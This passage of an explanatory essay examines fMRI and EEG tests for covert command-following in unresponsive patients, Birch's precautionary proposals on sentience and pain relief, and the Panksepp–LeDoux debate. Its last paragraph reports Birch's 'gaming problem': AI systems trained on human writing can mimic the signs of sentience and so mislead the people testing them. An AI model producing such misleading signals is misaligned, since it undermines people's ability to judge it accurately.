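The right-hand column gives the best available estimate of sensitivity, because these patients had shown that they could understand or use language. The tests missed 69 of the 112, or 62 per cent. Bodien and colleagues suggest that this was because holding an image in mind for minutes takes more attention and memory than obeying one command, and because the centres set strict thresholds to avoid false positives. The tests had also missed some healthy volunteers, detecting 70 to 100 per cent of them, depending on the study.

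If the tests were as sensitive in the 241 patients who followed no command at the bedside as in those who followed commands, and if there were no false positives, the 60 responses would imply that about 156 of the 241 could follow commands covertly. A false-positive rate of 5 per cent would reduce this to about 144. Neither number is a reliable estimate, because the two groups may differ in many ways. But when a test misses more than half of the people it should detect, a negative result is only weak evidence that a patient cannot follow commands.

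Specificity is harder to estimate, as Nachev and Hacker had warned. In a small study, *Functional MRI Motor Imagery Tasks to Detect Command Following* (2017), the tennis task detected nine of ten healthy volunteers, none of three patients who followed commands at the bedside, and two of seven who did not. Measured against the bedside examination, that is a sensitivity of 0 per cent and a specificity of 71.4 per cent. But the two "false positives" could be patients with hidden awareness, whom the test is meant to find. The true sensitivity could also be as high as about 71 per cent, because only three of the patients followed commands at the bedside.

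fMRI and EEG hardly agreed with each other in the six-centre study. The usual measure of agreement, kappa, is 1 when two tests always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce. Between fMRI and EEG it was 0.02 to 0.04. Bodien and colleagues suggest that patients' awareness may have fluctuated between the tests, or that the tests may measure different things. Random error could also produce such a figure. If nearly all the patients could follow commands and each test missed many of them at random, kappa would be close to zero. It would also be close to zero if hardly any could and the positives were mostly noise. Agreement between the tests therefore gives almost no support to an individual result.

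Results also varied from 2 per cent of patients at one centre to 45 per cent at another. The centres used different tasks and analyses and recruited different patients, and the study cannot separate the effects of these differences. The same problem may affect the figures in the table. Two independent tests that detected 18 and 13 per cent of patients would together detect about 29 per cent, but 46 per cent of patients who had both tests responded. Probably these patients were more able than the others, or the centres that used both tests had more sensitive or more lenient methods.

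The 25 per cent rate of covert command-following cannot be generalised to all unresponsive patients, because the centres recruited whichever patients were available, including long-term survivors whose families had enrolled them and who could reach a specialist hospital. Patients who responded had a median age at injury of 30.5, against 45.3 for the rest, and more often had traumatic injuries. Among patients who followed no command at the bedside, 39 of 108 with traumatic injuries responded, compared with 4 of 45 with injuries from cardiac arrest or other loss of oxygen. An earlier meta-analysis, *Covert Cognition in Disorders of Consciousness* (2020), found a similar overall share, 156 of 592 patients, but rated 72 per cent of its studies as having a high risk of bias.

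Thirty-two of the 60 people were not in Carol's position, because they had a diagnosis of minimally conscious "minus" and doctors already credited them with some awareness. The other 28 were 20 per cent of the 140 patients diagnosed as comatose or vegetative. The study required only one examination with the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised, and Wang and colleagues had found that repeated examinations move many patients out of the vegetative category. Some of the 28 might have shown signs of awareness if examined again the next day.

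### Controlling a tone

In 2026 Claassen's group, which had previously worked on detecting responses, published a study in *Brain* that let patients use their responses to control a sound. A computer converted the EEG of each of 41 unresponsive intensive-care patients into a beeping tone, and the patient could try to raise or lower its frequency. About a third managed to control it. With a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, about two of the 41 would appear to succeed by chance.

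Unlike the patients in the earlier EEG studies, these patients could hear the effect of what they were doing and adjust it. But raising a tone on request is still following a command. To communicate, a patient would have to use the tone to express something the researchers had not already specified, such as a "yes" to a question about pain. The researchers would need to agree on a code with the patient and check it with questions whose answers they could verify. Monti's patient communicated in 2010, though slowly and in a scanner.

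Each answer would also have to be reliable, which is harder than beating chance over a whole session. If a patient moved the tone in the intended direction 70 per cent of the time, enough trials would provide convincing evidence of control, but three in ten answers would be wrong. Even if every question were asked five times and the majority answer taken, about one answer in six would be wrong. In Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *A Brain-Computer Interface May Give Unresponsive ICU Patients a Voice* (2026), Claassen calls the system "only a first step".

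### What guidelines recommend

Clinical guidelines permit these tests but do not make them routine. The 2020 European guideline advises doctors to consider command-following tests with EEG or fMRI as part of a wider assessment. The 2018 US guideline allows them when the bedside examination remains ambiguous. In November 2026, Gorenshtein and colleagues described both recommendations as weak. In Britain, the Royal College of Physicians' 2020 guideline calls for more research before doctors use the tests in ordinary practice.

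According to Bodien and colleagues, only a few academic medical centres in the world have the staff and equipment to run these tests, and there is no standard way of running them or analysing the results. Gorenshtein and colleagues want anyone who reports a positive result to state how often the complete procedure, including any repeat tests, gives a positive result when no commands are given, and how often it detects people who are responding.

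## Jonathan Birch's use of the test in 2024

Few hospitals can run these tests, and a negative result is weak evidence that a patient is unaware, so doctors have to treat most unresponsive patients without knowing whether they are aware. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), the London philosopher Jonathan Birch asks how doctors should treat these patients. He discusses beings whose capacity to feel is in doubt, including people with brain injuries, fetuses, other animals and AI systems, and recommends precautions in proportion to the risk of causing suffering.

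Birch counts a clear response to a demanding mental task among the best signs of hidden experience. His example is a patient who uses tennis and house imagery to answer questions. He cites Owen's 2006 paper alongside the 2010 study by Monti and colleagues, but his description fits only the 2010 study, because nobody asked Carol any questions in the 2006 one. The 2010 result is also harder to dismiss as an automatic response to a word. Birch writes that the patient answered as unambiguously and accurately as healthy volunteers, which slightly overstates the result, because the scan gave no usable answer to one of the six questions.

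Like Owen, Birch does not treat failure on such a task as strong evidence against awareness, because an injury can disrupt attention, language or intention without ending experience. In *Can she hear me?* (2026), Alice Hawkins, a palliative care specialist in Los Angeles, recounts an fMRI study in which three people showed no sign of following commands. One of them later recovered enough to report that she had understood the task and tried to do it.

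### From awareness to feeling

Families often most want to know whether their relative is suffering, but the imagery test does not measure suffering. Birch defines sentience as the capacity for valenced experience, which feels good or bad. A being could in principle be phenomenally conscious without being sentient in this sense. Birch mentions a speculation by Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka that the earliest nervous systems produced a feeling with no content, like static on a television screen. If that feeling was neither good nor bad, an animal that felt nothing else would be conscious but not sentient.

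A positive result on the imagery test is evidence that a patient understands language and can sustain attention and act on an intention. To conclude that the patient is sentient, one must also assume that the patient is having experiences, which Owen's critics dispute, and that some of those experiences can feel good or bad. The second assumption is fairly safe for a human being, because someone who can follow instructions and remember a father's name would normally be able to feel pain and comfort too.

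The reverse inference, from failing the test to having no experience, is much weaker. A newborn would fail, and so would an adult who had lost all language but could still feel pain. Birch therefore treats whether a patient has covert valenced experience as a separate question from whether they can covertly follow commands, and suspects that the two may not be closely correlated after a severe injury.

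### Panksepp's midbrain hypothesis

The main scientific support for this suspicion comes from the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who proposed that raw feelings such as fear and rage arise in the midbrain, at the top of the brainstem. He gave a central role to a small region there called the periaqueductal gray. He thought the cortex, the brain's outer layer, lets people reflect on and describe their feelings, but that they could have the feelings without it.

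Panksepp, Fuchs and colleagues (2007), in *Does any aspect of mind survive brain damage*, applied this idea to the vegetative state. The injuries that cause it typically damage the cortex, the thalamus or the connections between them, but seldom severely damage the brainstem. A patient might therefore still feel pain, fear or thirst without being able to think about it. This argument does not depend on Owen's experiment, about which Panksepp and colleagues were sceptical. They suggested that Carol's brain may have responded automatically or, more probably, that her doctors had misdiagnosed her.

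Much of the evidence for the hypothesis comes from animals. Electrically stimulating the brain below the cortex produces coordinated fear or rage in rats, but stimulating the cortex rarely produces any emotional response. Animals also switch some kinds of stimulation on and others off, as if they liked or disliked them. In monkeys and cats, slight damage to the periaqueductal gray can sharply reduce motivation, and extensive damage leaves the animal unresponsive. Rats still play after researchers destroy their neocortex (the layered part of the cortex found only in mammals) soon after birth. Panksepp and colleagues add that children born without the higher parts of the brain seem to respond emotionally to the world, especially if they grow up with affectionate care.

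Birch considers the hypothesis reasonable but is not convinced, because a rival theory can explain the same observations. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux holds that circuits below the cortex can produce defensive behaviour without any feeling, and that a feeling arises only when the cortex represents their activity again. If LeDoux is right, stimulating a rat's brain may trigger fearful behaviour without the experience of fear. Damage to the midbrain could still end consciousness, much as unplugging a television turns off the picture even though the picture is not in the cable.

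The evidence for LeDoux's side is also inconclusive. In one experiment that Birch discusses, thirsty volunteers poured and drank more of a soft drink after seeing happy faces than after angry ones, although the faces appeared too briefly for them to notice. Their reported mood did not change, which suggests that an emotional process can affect behaviour without being felt. But the volunteers may have felt a change too slight to report, and priming experiments in general have replicated poorly.

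The animals and children without a cortex are an imperfect guide to Carol's condition, because they were born without it or lost it while their brains could still reorganise. Panksepp and colleagues accept that losing the cortex in adulthood is far more disabling, but they still think it highly probable that vegetative patients retain some feeling. They ask readers to accept only that this is a "realistic possibility". Birch adopts this weaker claim, which is enough for his purposes because a precaution requires only a credible risk of harm. The claim covers every vegetative patient, including those who show no response in a scanner. A positive imagery test can therefore raise confidence that a patient is sentient, but a negative one cannot rule sentience out.

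The British clinicians Wade and Hanrahan make a stronger claim in *Do some people with a prolonged disorder of consciousness experience pain?* (2025). They conclude that patients who grimace or groan during painful procedures probably feel pain at that moment, although they are unlikely to anticipate it, understand its significance or remember it. They argue this partly because pain networks in the lower brain tend to survive injury, and because painkillers reduce the behaviour. The effect of painkillers does little to decide between Panksepp and LeDoux, since a drug that dampened an unconscious circuit would also reduce the grimacing.

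### The "assume sentient" proposals

In 1994, a task force of five American medical societies stated that vegetative patients are "unaware and insensate" and cannot consciously feel pain. Birch objects less to this view than to the task force's certainty, since the search for the brain basis of consciousness was then at an early stage. Under the more cautious British guideline of 2020, clinicians should treat pain-related behaviour as a sign of discomfort "at least until there is clear evidence to the contrary". Birch would remove that qualification, because nobody has a firm idea of what such evidence would be.

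His first proposal is that clinicians should treat pain in patients with any disorder of consciousness, not only in those diagnosed as minimally conscious. They should interpret a movement or sound as a sign of pain or distress if it would count as one in a conscious patient. Clinicians still often undertreat pain in patients with these disorders, according to a 2026 review, *The Meaning of Pain in the Clinical Management of Patients*.

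Birch then extends the principle beyond pain relief to all important clinical decisions. If a patient has sleep-wake cycles, clinicians should assume that the patient may have good and bad experiences, and has an interest in avoiding suffering and achieving well-being. Hawkins, who cites Birch, argues that patients can benefit from comfortable surroundings, music and the voices of people they love, whatever a scan shows.

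The proposals matter most when a family and medical team agree that keeping a patient alive is no longer in the patient's interests. Many patients breathe unaided and need only tube feeding, so in Britain and many other countries the only lawful way to let them die is to withdraw food and water. Death can take two to three weeks. If Panksepp is right, the patient may feel thirst throughout, and LeDoux's theory is not well enough established to rule this out. Birch adds that doctors may hold back sedatives and painkillers for fear of prosecution if the dose proves fatal. At a minimum, he wants the law to protect them from punishment once the team has decided to withdraw food and water.

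Birch thinks a more humane option would also give some patients a better chance of recovery. In the first days after an injury, many patients depend on a ventilator, and withdrawing it brings a quick death. Families who dread a slow death later therefore have a reason to decide early, when the prognosis is least certain. He cites a Canadian study in which 70.2 per cent of deaths in neurological intensive care after brain injury involved the withdrawal of treatment, about half of them within three days. He argues that if families knew a humane death would remain possible, doctors could normally wait until the patient's condition had stabilised.

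Birch would also phase out the distinction between the vegetative and minimally conscious states in treatment and law. Clinicians would instead use the broader diagnosis of prolonged disorder of consciousness and describe what each patient can do. His two main reasons are that doctors often misdiagnose patients and that the distinction implies vegetative patients are not even minimally conscious, which nobody knows to be true. Renaming the vegetative state "unresponsive wakefulness syndrome" removes an offensive word but keeps that implication.

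Wade and Hanrahan also reject the categories, because arousal varies continuously and fluctuates within the same person. But they dispute the misdiagnosis rate of about 40 per cent that Birch cites, and attribute it to this natural variation. If they are right, many of the doctors behind that figure made no mistake but saw the patient on a worse day. Most of Birch's argument would still hold without the figure, since a label that can change within a week is a poor reason to withhold pain relief.

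### The costs of precaution

A review in *Nature*, quoted on the book's website, recommends *The Edge of Sentience* to any thinking person with "a stomach for uncertainty". Clinicians and families would also need to tolerate uncertainty, because Birch proposes that they act on a possibility that no current test can confirm or exclude.

One risk is that relatives who hear that a patient may be able to feel will also expect the patient to recover. Birch anticipates this and states that assuming sentience implies nothing about prognosis. Patients who respond to the test do tend to recover better, but Hawkins warns against "uncritical optimism". About 60 per cent of patients with cognitive motor dissociation do not regain even partial independence, and 15 to 30 per cent never regain consciousness. The latter figure presumably refers to consciousness that others can observe, because a positive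 test suggests that these patients were already conscious. Hawkins also expects some relatives to be distressed by the thought that the patient is conscious and in pain, and others to find their visits more meaningful.

The diagnostic categories also help doctors predict recovery. Birch accepts this use, though he expects more precise measures to replace them. But decisions about life support depend heavily on prognosis, so if doctors keep using the categories for prognosis, the categories will still influence decisions that he does not want based on them. His position is consistent if doctors treat "vegetative" only as evidence about the patient's future, alongside the cause of the injury and the patient's age, and never as evidence that the patient feels nothing now. Clinicians may find it hard to use the category for the first purpose without also using it for the second.

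Pain relief also has drawbacks. Panksepp and colleagues argue that drugs which ease dying do no additional harm if the patient feels nothing. That is plausible once everyone has given up hope of recovery, but less so for a patient who might improve. Hawkins notes that pain treatment can conflict with rehabilitation and with keeping the patient alert. Sedation can also make a conscious patient fail a command-following test, so sedating a patient as a precaution against suffering may hide the evidence of awareness that doctors are looking for.

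If clinicians assumed sentience whatever the scan showed, they would no longer use it to decide who receives pain relief, but it would still help with prognosis and might let a few patients communicate. A patient who can answer "yes" or "no" could tell doctors whether a painkiller is working, which they cannot learn by assuming sentience. Hawkins wants clinicians to explore using the scan for communication even with patients who will never live independently. Few of these patients are likely to be able to give informed consent to treatment, because they tire easily, their attention fluctuates, and yes-or-no answers leave little room to discuss risks and alternatives.

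A positive result would also be evidence of some kinds of suffering. Hawkins emphasises existential distress, such as anguish at having lost control over one's life, and thinks clinicians should consider it possible in every patient. But such distress seems to require some understanding of one's situation, and a positive result is evidence of that understanding. The result could matter even more for comatose patients, because Birch's general proposal does not cover patients without sleep-wake cycles. His proposal on pain relief does cover them.

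### Extending the test to other populations

In the 2024 paper *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond*, Bayne, Seth, Owen and colleagues examine how researchers could extend a test from people who can report their experiences to those who cannot. They call Owen's argument from the bedside examination "redeployment", because it applies an accepted test in a new form. The argument assumes that the bedside test is valid, so it cannot justify using the new test on populations where nobody has established the old one.

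Bayne and colleagues prefer to validate tests in stages. Researchers would first identify several tests whose results agree in healthy adults. They would then try those tests on neighbouring populations, such as unresponsive patients and infants, and revise their confidence in each test before moving on to populations less like healthy adults. This approach is modelled on the history of the thermometer, which people first judged by their own sense of hot and cold and later used to correct that sense.

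This strategy has already run into difficulty in patients. Bayne and colleagues expect two tests that both detect consciousness to agree, but in the six-centre study the fMRI and EEG results agreed hardly more often than they would by chance. Sentience is a further problem because healthy adults can both follow commands and feel pain. Results from them therefore cannot show how often an injured person can still feel pain after losing the ability to follow commands.

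In *To test the boundaries of consciousness, study animals*, Brown, Paul and Birch argue for beginning with a wider range of subjects, because researchers can apply many tests to many species and so see more easily which results go together. They also ask why Bayne's group rates covert command-following as more promising for AI than for monkeys. Bayne, Seth and colleagues (2024) reply in *Animals and the iterative natural kind strategy* that they would not leave animals until last, but that evidence from healthy adults must come first. For example, researchers learned to associate rapid-eye-movement sleep with experience only because people reported their dreams. The order of study matters for Panksepp's hypothesis, which relies heavily on rats that cannot report whether they feel anything.

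Birch thinks that behavioural tests face a "gaming problem" when applied to AI systems that learn from human writing. Such writing contains much about how people express feelings and what others find convincing, so a system can reproduce the signs of sentience whether or not it feels anything, even without intending to deceive. Animals don't have this information, so Birch gives their behaviour more weight as evidence of sentience. For AI, he recommends looking for evidence in the system's internal computations instead.
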